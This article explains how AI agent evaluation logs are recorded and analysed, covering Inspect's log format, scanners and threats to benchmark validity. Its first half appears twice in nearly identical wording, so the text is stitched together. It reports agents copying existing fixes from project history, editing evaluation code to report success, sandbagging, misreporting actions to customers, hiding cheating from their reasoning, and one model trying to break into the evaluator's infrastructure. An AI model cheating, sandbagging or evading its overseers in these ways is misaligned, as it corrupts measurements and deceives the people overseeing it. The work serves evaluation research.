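# Structured evaluation logs as data for the automated analysis of AI agents

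## What an evaluation log records and why scores are not enough

An evaluation log is the machine-readable record that testing software keeps while an AI agent works through a set of tasks. It holds what the agent received, what it wrote, which tools it called, what those tools returned and how each attempt scored. Most benchmark reports give only the scores, usually as a pass rate. Several research groups now analyze the rest of the record too, by loading it into databases, querying it and having language models read the text. Much of this work uses Inspect, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), to run evaluations and write the logs, and Docent, from the research lab Transluce, to store and search them.

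### One run

Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether a language model can repair software. The task is to fix a small date library that swaps day and month for British users. The model gets a short bug report, and hidden tests check whether its repair works. A language model only produces text, so the evaluator wraps it in a *scaffold*, which consists of the prompts, the tools (here a command line and a file editor) and the control loop that feeds each tool's result back to the model and requests the next step. The model and scaffold together form an *agent*, which uses tools in a loop and chooses its own next steps towards a goal. The *harness* is the software around the agent that runs the evaluation. It starts a fresh copy of the library in an isolated container, passes on the bug report, records every call to the model and runs the hidden tests at the end.

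A *run* is one attempt by one agent at one task. In this run, the agent reads the bug report, runs the library's existing tests and lists the project's history with `git log --all`. It then opens one entry, edits four lines of the parser, runs the tests again and submits. The hidden tests pass, and the harness records a score of 1.

The *transcript* consists of the messages, tool calls and tool results in order. The *log* stores the transcript of every run in the evaluation, along with the configuration, scores, errors, timings and token counts. Someone who saw only the score would conclude that the model can repair date parsers. The transcript shows that the history entry dates from after the bug report and contains the maintainers' own fix, which the agent's four lines match exactly.

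A *scanner* can find this without anyone having to read every transcript. A scanner is any automated check that takes a transcript, or part of one, and returns a structured result. A crude one searches the tool calls for `git log --all`. A more flexible one, also called an LLM judge, has a language model read the transcript and determine whether the agent copied its answer.

The date library example is invented, but a real model has done the same thing. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its logs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of past bugs in open-source projects. It found that in two of 498 tasks, OpenAI's o3 had fetched a newer version of the library it had to repair and read the existing fix.

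### Inputs, execution and outputs

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines log analysis as the systematic tracking and study of an agent's inputs, step-by-step execution and outputs during a benchmark evaluation.

An agent's inputs come from several sources. The benchmark supplies the task and its constraints, the scaffold supplies the tools and stop conditions, and the model's provider may add its own system prompt. Reconstructing exactly what the agent saw can therefore be difficult, and inputs from different sources can conflict. In one evaluation that Kirgis and colleagues cite, the benchmark's prompt called for the agent to abstain, while the scaffold's prompt encouraged it to return as much context as possible.

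During execution, the model writes a completion, often with a chain of reasoning, and the scaffold carries out any tool call in it. The environment returns a result or an error, which goes into the next step. This loop continues until it meets a stop condition, which may take a handful of calls or several thousand. The outputs are the agent's submission and the verdict of the benchmark's grader. The grader may be a string match, a set of unit tests or another language model. Because graders make mistakes, Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision as well as the submission.

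The division is useful because different questions require different layers. The execution is enough to show whether an agent wrote its own tests. Deciding whether opening the project history was cheating also requires the instructions, and perhaps more. For measurement purposes, CAISI counts a solution as cheating when it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model could have known that intent. The log won't contain the intent unless someone writes it down. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes from a survey of 90 studies that a detailed log may still lack the evidence needed to support a given claim.

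### Three inferences from a score

Developers and buyers use benchmark scores to decide what to release and what to trust with real work. Kirgis and colleagues divide this use of scores into three inferences, each of which can fail.

An evaluation has *internal validity* if agents with high scores have the skill being tested and agents with low scores lack it. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, estimated the length of the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The same runs gave an estimate of about 11 hours when cheating attempts were counted as failures, 71 hours when they were excluded, and more than 270 hours when they were counted as successes. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Detecting the cheating showed that the measurement was unreliable but did not provide a better estimate.

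*External validity* concerns whether capability carries over to real-world use. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. About half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests would not have been merged, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among the reviewers.

The last inference is from capability to safe deployment, and Kirgis and colleagues call this step *safety evaluation*. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) used GPT-5 to check for violations on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. It found that in 27–78% of reported successes the agent had committed a violation, such as misstating a policy or claiming to have done something it had not.

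Kirgis and colleagues developed their taxonomy of threats by reading hundreds of logs and then comparing the patterns they found with published reports from evaluators. The examples below come from that review.

| Inference | Threat | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Score to capability (score too high) | Benchmark lookup | A web agent finds the benchmark's dataset online and copies the answers |
| | Shortcuts and reward hacking | An agent returns hard-coded solutions |
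| | Infrastructure manipulation | An agent edits the evaluation code so that it reports success |
| Score to capability (score too low) | Sandbagging | o3 reasons that it should answer physics questions wrongly on purpose |
| | Environmental barriers | Tool errors account for half or more of failed tasks in some evaluations |
| | Grading artifacts | A scoring bug lowers Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16% |
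| | Refusals | A model declines a cyber task and the grader records inability |
| Capability to real-world use | Scaffold limitations | Models tuned for their maker's scaffold do worse in open-source ones |
| | Resource limits | Cyber agents keep improving up to 50 million tokens, far beyond most budgets |
| | Persistent failure modes | CAPTCHAs and pop-ups stop web agents |
| | Intermediate capabilities | Agents write useful unit tests but still fail the full task |
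| | Output quality | Code passes the tests but maintainers would reject it |
| Capability to safe deployment | Costly actions | An agent refunds or charges more than double the correct amount |
| | Constraint violations | Nearly 40% of web agents' successes break a written policy |
| | Dangerous reasoning | o3 considers underperforming, then answers honestly |

A good part of the table concerns scores that are too low, although discussion of log analysis tends to centre on cheating. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (Wynne and Ududec, 2025) points out that a pass rate alone does not show how many more tasks a model could solve with better engineering around it. For a safety evaluator, a score that is too low may be the worse error, because it makes a dangerous capability look absent.

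CAISI uses "external validity" for the damage that loopholes do to a benchmark, while Kirgis and colleagues treat that damage as a problem of internal validity. They acknowledge that where they draw the line between the two depends on the purpose of the test. A tight token budget threatens internal validity if the benchmark is meant to measure general skill at cyberattacks, but it is a question of external validity if the benchmark is meant to measure one model with one scaffold on one budget.

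### What makes a log queryable

If 400 runs like the one above were saved as a folder of text files, reading them all would take too long. A person could read a few, but CAISI warns that spot checks can miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating. A text search for `git log --all` would find every file containing that text, but it wouldn't separate the runs in which the agent typed the command from those in which a bug report mentioned it. It also wouldn't show which runs passed or which model produced them, unless whoever saved the files had recorded those facts in the same place and the same way every time.

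Inspect can turn its evaluation logs into tables with one row per evaluation, run, message or event. An event is a timestamped entry such as a model call or a tool call. UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* explains that each run, which Inspect calls a "sample", has a globally unique `sample_id`. Separate fields identify the task in the dataset (`id`) and the repetition (`epoch`). An analyst can therefore tell the fifth attempt at task 12 from the first, even after pooling many evaluations. Every row in the message and event tables includes the `sample_id` of its run and the `eval_id` of its evaluation.

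An analyst can use those links to find out whether runs that consulted the project history passed more often. The analyst selects the tool calls that read the history, then uses `sample_id` to find each run's score and `eval_id` to find the model's name. UK AISI gives a simpler example that joins two tables on `eval_id` to list every run by a Google model.

Typed fields matter because an analyst can average a score only if it is a number in every row, and can compare token counts only if none of them is a phrase like "about 40k". A column definition in Inspect gives the field's name, its location in the log, and optionally its type and whether it is required. By default, the import stops with an error when a required field is missing, so the analyst knows about the gap before analyzing the data. Other tools also use the sample as their unit. When Docent imports Inspect logs, for example,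 each sample becomes one agent run, according to Transluce.

Wang and colleagues call agent logs semi-structured because the hierarchy and metadata follow a fixed form while the messages are free text. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe searching for refusals in cybersecurity runs. Their scanner for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" caught a few cases but missed clear refusals worded differently, so they switched to a scanner that uses a language model. A shared structure can also hide differences in meaning. Two harnesses may both have a numeric field named `score`, which in one records whether all tests passed and in the other the share that passed. A database will average the two without raising an error.

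### Could better benchmarks replace log analysis?

Kirgis and colleagues answer several objections, including the worry that every automated judge needs its own judge. Two others concern whether anyone should read logs at all. One is that the problems above are faults in benchmarks and should be fixed by building better ones. Kirgis and colleagues accept this in theory, but argue that in practice tasks are getting longer and environments more open, and no designer can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find.

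OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports them up to a point. In February, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* dropped that benchmark as contaminated and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, whose makers had designed it as an improvement. By July, OpenAI had estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken, and had withdrawn the recommendation. An automated filter had read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and had flagged 286 of 731 tasks for closer review. But the engineers who examined those tasks formed their first judgement from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution, before they looked at any transcript. A careful reader can tell that a test is too strict from the test itself. Logs helped OpenAI decide where to look, but many of the faults could probably have been found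 without them.

Shortcuts are different, because they appear only when an agent takes them. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that an audit at Cursor, a company that sells coding agents, found that in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro, the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Scores fell sharply once Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access. The solution was a better benchmark, as the objection predicts, but the trajectories showed how common the shortcut was.

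Good design does not make log analysis unnecessary, at least where agents have a command line or a network connection, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut. This argument is weaker for a closed task whose answer a program can check completely. It also slightly weakens the case for automated scanning, since the people who write scanners cannot foresee every shortcut either, and a scanner for known tricks will miss a new one.

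### Do only outcomes matter?

The other objection is that an agent that succeeds by an unexpected method has still succeeded. On this view, evaluators should not prescribe methods, and anyone who worries about harmful actions can build a separate test for them.

An agent can depart from the expected steps and still do a task well. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises developers not to enforce a rigid sequence of tool calls on complex tasks, because an unexpected path may be entirely correct. *Agent Evals Are Living System Tests*, a set of notes on an Anthropic engineering post, describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written but got the customer a better result. Some rule violations also matter much less than others. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a study of procedural violations on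 a successor to τ-bench, one common breach was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. The protocol forbids this, but it need not change the outcome of the task.

Kirgis and colleagues reply that the objection rests on confusing evaluation with deployment. A benchmark run is valuable only for predicting what the agent will do elsewhere. I think they are clearly right, and the date library shows why.

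## What an evaluation log records and why scores are not enough

An evaluation log is the machine-readable record that testing software keeps while an AI agent works through a set of tasks. It contains what the agent received, what it wrote, which tools it called, what those tools returned and how each attempt scored. Most benchmark reports give only the scores, usually as a pass rate. Several research groups now also analyze the rest of the record by loading it into databases, querying it and having language models read the text. Much of this work uses two programs. Inspect, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), runs evaluations and writes the logs. Docent, from the research lab Transluce, stores and searches them.

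### One run

Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether a language model can repair software. The task is to fix a small date library that swaps day and month for British users. A short bug report describes the fault, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. A language model by itself only produces text, so the evaluator wraps it in a *scaffold*, which consists of the prompts, the tools (here a command line and a file editor) and the control loop that returns each tool's result to the model and requests the next step. The model and scaffold together form an *agent*, which chooses its own next steps towards a goal. The *harness* is the software that runs the evaluation. It starts a fresh copy of the library in an isolated container, gives the agent the bug report, records every call to the model and runs the hidden tests at the end.

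A *run* is one attempt by one agent at one task. In this run, the agent reads the bug report, runs the library's existing tests, lists the project's history with `git log --all`, opens one entry, edits four lines of the parser, runs the tests again and submits. The hidden tests pass, and the harness records a score of 1.

The ordered messages, tool calls and tool results make up the *transcript*. The *log* is the stored record of the whole evaluation, containing the transcripts of every run along with the configuration, scores, errors, timings and token counts. The transcript shows that the history entry dates from after the bug report and contains the maintainers' own fix, which the agent's four lines match exactly. Without the transcript, a reader would conclude from the score that the model can repair date parsers.

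A *scanner* can find this without anyone opening every transcript by hand. A scanner is any automated check that takes all or part of a transcript and returns a structured result. A crude one searches the tool calls for `git log --all`. A more flexible kind, called a *reader* or LLM judge, uses a language model to judge from the transcript whether the agent copied its answer.

The date library is fictional, but agents do behave this way. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own logs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of past bugs in open-source projects. It found that in two of 498 tasks, OpenAI's o3 had downloaded a newer version of the library it had to repair and read how someone else had fixed the bug.

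### Inputs, execution and outputs

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) defines log analysis as the systematic tracking and study of an agent's inputs, step-by-step execution and outputs during a benchmark evaluation.

An agent's inputs come from several sources. The benchmark supplies the task and its constraints, the scaffold supplies the tools and stop conditions, and the model's provider may add its own system prompt. It can therefore be difficult to reconstruct exactly what the agent received, and inputs from different sources can conflict. In one evaluation that Kirgis and colleagues cite, the benchmark's prompt called for the agent to abstain, while the scaffold's prompt encouraged it to return as much context as possible.

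During execution, the model writes a completion, often with a chain of reasoning, and the scaffold carries out any tool call in it. The environment returns a result or an error, which goes into the next step. The loop continues until a stop condition is met, which may take a handful of calls or several thousand. The outputs are the agent's submission and the decision of the benchmark's grader. The grader may be a string match, a set of unit tests or another language model. Because graders make mistakes, Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision as well as the submission.

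The division is useful because different questions need different layers. The execution is enough to show whether an agent wrote its own tests. Deciding whether opening the project history was cheating also requires the instructions, and perhaps more. For measurement purposes, CAISI counts a solution as cheating when it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model could have known that intent. The log won't contain that intent unless someone writes it down. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude from a survey of 90 studies that a detailed log may still lack the evidence that a given claim needs.

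### Three inferences from a score

Developers and buyers use benchmark scores to decide what to release and what to trust with real work. Kirgis and colleagues break this use of scores into three inferences, each of which can fail.

Scores measure capability only if the evaluation has *internal validity*, meaning that agents with high scores have the tested skill and agents with low scores lack it. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI agents, estimated the length of software task, in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol completes with a 50% success rate. The same runs gave an estimate of about 11 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours when they were excluded, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement, so detecting the cheating revealed the problem without producing a reliable estimate.

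*External validity* concerns whether capability carries over to real-world use. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches. They would have rejected about half of those that passed SWE-bench's tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the reviews.

The last inference is from capability to safe deployment, which Kirgis and colleagues call *safety evaluation*. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) used GPT-5 as a judge on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and found that 27–78% of reported successes concealed a violation, such as a misstated policy or a claim to have done something the agent had not done.

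Kirgis and colleagues built their taxonomy of threats by reading hundreds of logs and then comparing the patterns they found with published reports from evaluators. The examples below come from that review.

| Inference | Threat | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Score to capability (score too high) | Benchmark lookup | A web agent finds the benchmark's dataset online and copies the answers |
| | Shortcuts and reward hacking | An agent returns hard-coded solutions |
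| | Infrastructure manipulation | An agent edits the evaluation code so that it reports success |
| Score to capability (score too low) | Sandbagging | o3 reasons that it should answer physics questions wrongly on purpose |
| | Environmental barriers | Tool errors account for half or more of failed tasks in some evaluations |
| | Grading artifacts | A scoring bug lowers Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16% |
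| | Refusals | A model declines a cyber task and the grader records a failure |
| Capability to real-world use | Scaffold limitations | Models tuned for their maker's scaffold do worse in open-source ones |
| | Resource limits | Cyber agents keep improving as the budget grows to 50 million tokens |
| | Persistent failure modes | CAPTCHAs and pop-ups stop web agents |
| | Intermediate capabilities | Agents write useful unit tests but still fail the full task |
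| | Output quality | Code passes the tests but maintainers would reject it |
| Capability to safe deployment | Costly actions | An agent refunds or charges more than double the correct amount |
| | Constraint violations | Nearly 40% of web agents' successes break a written policy |
| | Dangerous reasoning | o3 considers underperforming, then answers honestly |

A good part of the table concerns scores that are too low, although discussion of log analysis tends to centre on cheating. Wynne and Ududec (2025), in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, point out that a pass rate alone does not show whether better engineering would let a model solve more tasks. For a safety evaluator, a score that is too low may be worse than one that is too high, because it makes a dangerous capability look absent.

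CAISI uses "external validity" for the damage that loopholes do to a benchmark, while Kirgis and colleagues count it as a problem of internal validity. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that where they draw the line between the two depends on the purpose of the test. A tight token budget threatens internal validity if the evaluator wants to measure general skill at cyberattacks, but it becomes a question of external validity if the evaluator wants to measure one model with one scaffold on one budget.

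### What makes a log queryable

If 400 runs like the one above were saved as a folder of text files, reading them all would take too long, and CAISI warns that spot checks can miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating. A text search for `git log --all` would find every file containing that string, but it would not separate runs in which the agent typed the command from runs in which a bug report mentioned it. The search also would not show which runs passed or which model produced them, unless every file recorded those facts in the same place and format.

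A queryable log defines its rows and identifiers in advance. Inspect can turn its logs into tables with one row per evaluation, run, message or event. Events are timestamped entries such as model calls and tool calls. UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* explains that each run (a "sample" in Inspect's vocabulary) has a globally unique `sample_id`. The separate `id` field identifies the task in the dataset, and `epoch` gives the repetition. An analyst can therefore distinguish the fifth attempt at task 12 from the first, even after pooling many evaluations. Every row in the message and event tables carries the `sample_id` of its run and the `eval_id` of its evaluation.

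Shared identifiers let an analyst combine data from different tables. To find out whether runs that consulted the project history passed more often, an analyst selects the tool calls that read the history, then uses `sample_id` to find each run's score and `eval_id` to find the model's name. UK AISI gives a simpler example, which joins two tables on `eval_id` to return every run by a Google model.

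Typed fields matter because an analyst can average a score only if it is a number in every row, and can compare token counts only if none of them is a phrase like "about 40k". A column definition in Inspect gives the field's name and location in the log, and can also specify its type and whether it is mandatory. By default, the import stops with an error when a mandatory field is missing, so the gap doesn't go unnoticed. According to Transluce, Docent turns each sample into one agent run when it imports Inspect logs.

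Wang and colleagues call agent logs semi-structured, because the hierarchy and metadata follow a fixed form while the messages are free text. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) searched the messages from cybersecurity runs for refusals. A scanner for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" caught a few cases but missed clear refusals in other wording, so they switched to a scanner that uses a language model. Logs that share a structure can also be misleading to compare. Two harnesses may both have a numeric field named `score`, but if one records whether all tests passed and the other records the share that passed, an average across the two is meaningless.

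### Could better benchmarks replace log analysis?

Kirgis and colleagues answer several objections, including that every automated judge would itself need a judge. Two others are about whether anyone should read logs at all. One is that the problems above are faults in benchmarks, and the remedy is to build better ones. Kirgis and colleagues agree in theory, but argue that in practice tasks are getting longer and environments more open, and no designer can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find.

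OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports them up to a point. In February, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* announced that the company had dropped that benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which had been designed as an improvement. By July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* had estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were faulty and withdrawn the recommendation. An automated filter had used the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts to flag 286 of 731 tasks for closer review. But the engineers who reviewed those tasks formed their first judgement from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution, before reading any transcript. A careful reader can spot an overly strict test from the test itself. Logs helped OpenAI decide where to look, but they were probably not indispensable for finding many of the faults.

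Shortcuts are different, because they appear only when an agent takes them. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit at Cursor, a company that sells coding agents, which found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro. Scores fell sharply once Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access. The remedy was a better benchmark, which is consistent with the objection, but Cursor used the transcripts to learn how common the problem was.

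So the reply refutes the claim that good design makes log analysis unnecessary, at least where agents have a command line or a network connection. It is weaker for a closed task with an answer that a program can check completely. It also slightly weakens the case for scanners, because if designers cannot foresee every shortcut, the people who write scanners cannot either, and a scanner for known tricks will miss a new one.

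### Do only outcomes matter?

The other objection is that an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has still succeeded. On this view, evaluators should not prescribe how an agent completes a task, and anyone worried about harmful actions can build a separate test for them.

Agents are sometimes right to depart from the expected steps. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises developers against enforcing a rigid sequence of tool calls on complex tasks, since an unexpected path may be entirely correct. *Agent Evals Are Living System Tests*, a set of notes on an Anthropic engineering post, describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy. The model failed the test as written but got the customer a better result. Rule violations also vary widely in seriousness. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a study of procedural violations on a successor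 to τ-bench, one common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. The protocol forbids this, but doing it need not change the outcome of the task.

Kirgis and colleagues reply that the objection confuses evaluation with deployment, because a benchmark run is valuable only for predicting what the agent will do elsewhere. Their argument is convincing, and it doesn't depend on whether copying is wrong. In the date library example, copying the maintainers' fix works only for bugs they have already fixed. A new bug would have no fix in the history to copy, so the score of 1 doesn't show whether the agent could fix it.

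The evidence does not have to come from logs. METR's maintainers found the gap between passing and mergeable code by reading finished patches, which is a better way of measuring the outcome. Many of the violations that Cao and colleagues count are also outcomes in a wider sense, since a customer who hears a false refund policy is worse off even if the airline's database ends up correct. But a grader has to read the transcript to check what the agent told the customer, so in these cases measuring the outcome better also requires logs.

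The objection is weakest for failed attempts. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a cyber evaluation that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. One model tried to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure by writing and running code on an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage, and a pass rate would have counted the run as an ordinary failure. Cheating can be hard to spot even in a log, because models in the same study often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. When the institute asked them about it afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. An evaluator who wants to know what an agent attempted has to examine the tool calls, because a chain of thought with no sign of cheating is weak evidence that none took place.

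## How the Inspect framework stores a run

An evaluator can examine an agent's tool calls only if the harness recorded them. Inspect uses the same log layout for a short quiz and for an agent that works for hours. According to *Inspect*, the framework's introductory page, the UK AI Security Institute develops the framework with Meridian Labs, and users can choose from more than 200 ready-made evaluations. In Inspect, a "task" is a whole evaluation with its dataset, agent and scorer, so the `task` field in a log holds the name of a benchmark, not of a single problem.

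### The top level of a log

Inspect writes one log per evaluation, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* guide describes the log's top-level fields. `version` is the file format version, currently 2. `status` can be `started`, `success`, `cancelled` or `error`. It describes the evaluation, not the agent, so an evaluation that reaches its end has the status `success` even if the agent fails every problem. The guide advises analysts to check this field before looking at any results.

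The `eval` field contains the run's specification: the benchmark and its version, the dataset, the model and its generation settings, the type of sandbox, and the limits on messages, tokens, time and cost. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.log*, the reference for these data types, also lists the Git commit of the source code and a `dirty` flag, which is true when the code had uncommitted changes. In that case, the commit alone does not identify the code that ran. Operators can change some settings, such as the token limit, during an evaluation. `eval` keeps the values set at launch, and a separate list, `config_updates`, records each change with its author and time.

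`plan` lists the solvers, Inspect's name for the steps that produce an answer. A solver can be a single model call or a complete agent, so much of the scaffold's configuration appears in this field.

`results` contains the metrics for each scorer, such as accuracy and its standard error, along with the numbers of scored and unscored runs. These counts matter because Inspect leaves unscored runs out of the average. Until July 2026, its standard model-graded scorers counted a run as incorrect when they could not find a grade in the grading model's reply. They now mark such a run as unscored, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026). If 60 of 100 runs pass, 30 fail and 10 have no readable grade, accuracy is 60% under the old rule and 67% under the new one.

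The `stats` field holds start and end times and token counts. Inspect also breaks down the token counts by role, so an analyst can separate the agent's tokens from the grader's. The `error` field contains the message and traceback if an error stopped the evaluation, and `samples` contains the runs.

When an evaluation attempts each problem several times, the last field, `reductions`, holds the combined score for each problem. The choice of method for combining the scores makes a large difference. Suppose that two of five attempts at the date library pass. Inspect's `mean` method gives 0.4. For two attempts drawn at random from the five, `pass_at` gives the probability that at least one passed, which is 0.7, and `pass_k` gives the probability that both passed, which is 0.1.

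This layout roughly matches Kirgis and colleagues' categories of inputs, execution and outputs, except that the log omits any system prompt the provider adds on its own servers, because Inspect can record only the request it sends.

### Inside one run

For the date library, a run's `input` is the bug report, and its `target` could be the names of the hidden tests that must pass. `messages` contains the conversation, and `output` contains the model's final output. `store` holds named values that the agent's tools and solvers can share, such as a list of files already checked. The log keeps these values as they were at the end of the run. Each run also has an error field, token counts and timings.

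`scores` holds a value for each scorer, with an optional explanation that can be more useful than the value. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026), a report on one system's results on a benchmark of research tasks, describes explanations that mark each rubric item as met or not met and give a reason. The report bases its item-by-item analysis on these explanations.

A run that used up its token budget and a run that gave a wrong answer can both score 0. The `limit` field distinguishes them by recording the type and value of the limit that stopped the run. Since August 2026 it has also recorded the reason, so an analyst can tell when an operator ended a run by hand.

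The `events` list contains everything that Inspect recorded during the run, in order. It is more detailed than the conversation in `messages`, which may be incomplete because some scaffolds shorten long conversations during the run and others use several agents, each with its own conversation.

### Events and spans

The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.event* defines the main event types:

| Event | Contents |
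|---|---|
| Model | The messages sent, the tools on offer, the settings, the output, and any retries or errors |
| Tool | The function, its arguments, its result, and whether Inspect shortened that result |
| Sandbox | A command executed or a file read or written in the container, with at most 100 lines each of input and output |
| Approval | A proposed tool call and the decision to approve, modify, reject, escalate or terminate |
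| State and store | Each change to the run's working state or to its store |
| Score | A final or intermediate score |
| Sample limit and error | What stopped the run early |
| Info, logger and input | Custom notes, messages from Python's logging system, and input from a person |
| Span begin and span end | The boundaries of a stage in the run |

By July 2026 Inspect distinguished 23 types, and later releases added others, including one for reviews of tool results.

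Tool and sandbox events overlap. A tool event records which function the harness called for the model and with what arguments, and a sandbox event records what the harness did in the container as a result. One call to a file editor may read a file and then write it back, which produces one tool event and two sandbox events. To find how often the agent edited a file, an analyst should therefore count tool events.

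Spans add the structure that a flat list lacks. An agent may call a second agent, which makes its own model and tool calls before the first one continues. When a stage starts, Inspect writes a span-begin event with an identifier, a name and the identifier of the parent span, if there is one. Other events carry the identifier of the span in which they occurred. Inspect's `event_tree` function uses these identifiers to put each event under its span and each span under its parent. If the scaffold had given the search of the date library's history to a second agent, part of the tree might look like this:

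```
repair agent
├── model     requests the existing tests
├── tool      runs the tests
├── history agent
│   ├── model     requests git log --all
│   └── tool      lists the history
├── model     requests an edit
└── tool      changes four lines
scoring
├── sandbox   runs the hidden tests
└── score     1
```

The tree shows which agent consulted the history. It also separates the agent's commands from the harness's. The hidden tests run in the same container as the agent's tests, so a search for test commands across all sandbox events would find both. Restricting the search to spans below the repair agent excludes the harness's commands.

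### File formats and partial reading

Inspect stores a log as either a plain-text `.json` file or an `.eval` file, the default, which is a compressed archive of smaller JSON files. The UK AI Security Institute says an `.eval` file is typically an eighth the size of the `.json` version. The archive in the *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* report was 112 MB and had 45 entries. Forty of them held one run each, and the others included a header, the score summaries and the reductions. Because each run has its own entry, a program can open one run without loading the rest.

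The contents are the same in both formats. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a project that collects evaluation results in a common schema, treats the two as one logical object and reads both through Inspect's programming interface. UK AISI recommends using that interface instead of parsing the files directly. For programs in other languages, the command `inspect log dump` prints any log as plain JSON. But a person can open text files in an ordinary editor. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, keeps `.eval` logs but also saves a readable text version with shortened outputs and a full version in JSON. Its logs can exceed 40 million tokens, too many for anyone to read by hand in any format.

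A log can take up several gigabytes, so Inspect lets an analyst read only part of it. The header contains everything except the runs, and is enough to compare the accuracy of different models. Summaries add one short record per run, with its score, token use and any error. An analyst can use them to find the runs that ended in an error and open only those in full. With `.eval` files, the analyst can also skip fields such as `events` or `store` when loading a run.

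Reading only the header used to save little time with `.json` files, because Inspect still parsed every run in the file. A change in June 2026 cut the time to read the header of one 29 MB log on remote storage from about 47 seconds to 0.4 seconds, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Inspect truncates long metadata strings in summaries to about 1,000 characters, so a text search over summaries can miss a match in the full record.

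### Why long runs need deduplication

A language model does not remember earlier calls, so a scaffold usually sends the whole conversation again each time. Suppose that an agent makes 200 model calls, each of which adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation. If every model event stores its full input, the first event contains 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the last 200,000. The total is

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 1,000 × (200 × 201) / 2 = 20,100,000 tokens.

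The conversation contains only 200,000 tokens. If each of *n* calls adds the same amount of text, the log holds (*n* + 1)/2 times as much text as the conversation, so the log grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. An agent that made 400 calls instead of 200 would produce a log of 80.2 million tokens for a conversation of 400,000 tokens.

Inspect reduces this in two ways. One way is to store an image or a long block of text as an attachment. If it appears in several places, Inspect stores it once and puts a short reference in each place. Attachments shrink the repeated blocks but do not shorten the list of messages in each model event, which still needs an entry for every earlier message.

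Since version 0.3.206, released on 15 April 2026, Inspect has stored repeated messages in a pool shared by the whole run, and each model event refers to them by their position in the pool. The same release switched the compression method to zstd. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the two changes together made logs about ten times smaller for typical agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench, with much larger reductions for longer runs. A tenfold reduction is less than the formula would give for most agent runs, presumably because attachments and the older compression had already removed some of the repetition. Users can convert old logs to the new format.

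Later releases mainly improved speed. The time needed to remove duplicates had grown with the square of the conversation's length, and a June release made that growth linear. In July, the UK AI Security Institute removed a similar slowdown in opening logs with many runs and made checking individual events about six times faster. Since late October, Inspect has uploaded only the newly finished runs when it updates a log on Amazon's S3 storage service, instead of sending the whole file again.

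This condensed storage can mislead a program that reads the JSON directly, because the program will find references where it expects text. A search for `git log --all` in the model events could find nothing, even though the model received that string in dozens of calls. Inspect's own functions can restore the text. Inspect Scout, a separate tool for scanning transcripts, can read the condensed form only in version 0.4.22 or later.

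### Crashes and retries

Inspect writes finished runs to the log in batches and keeps the rest in a temporary database. If the program crashes, the log's status remains `started`. The command `inspect log recover`, added in version 0.3.206, combines the runs from the log and the database in a new file.

By default, the command marks runs that were still in progress as cancelled, so that a later retry will repeat them. An operator can instead close them as errors. The recovered log can then have the status `success` even though some of its runs never finished, so an analyst who filters on `status` should still check the error field of each run. The UK AI Security Institute provides an optional cap on how many runs an operator can close this way, since many unfinished runs usually indicate a general failure, such as an outage at the model's provider.

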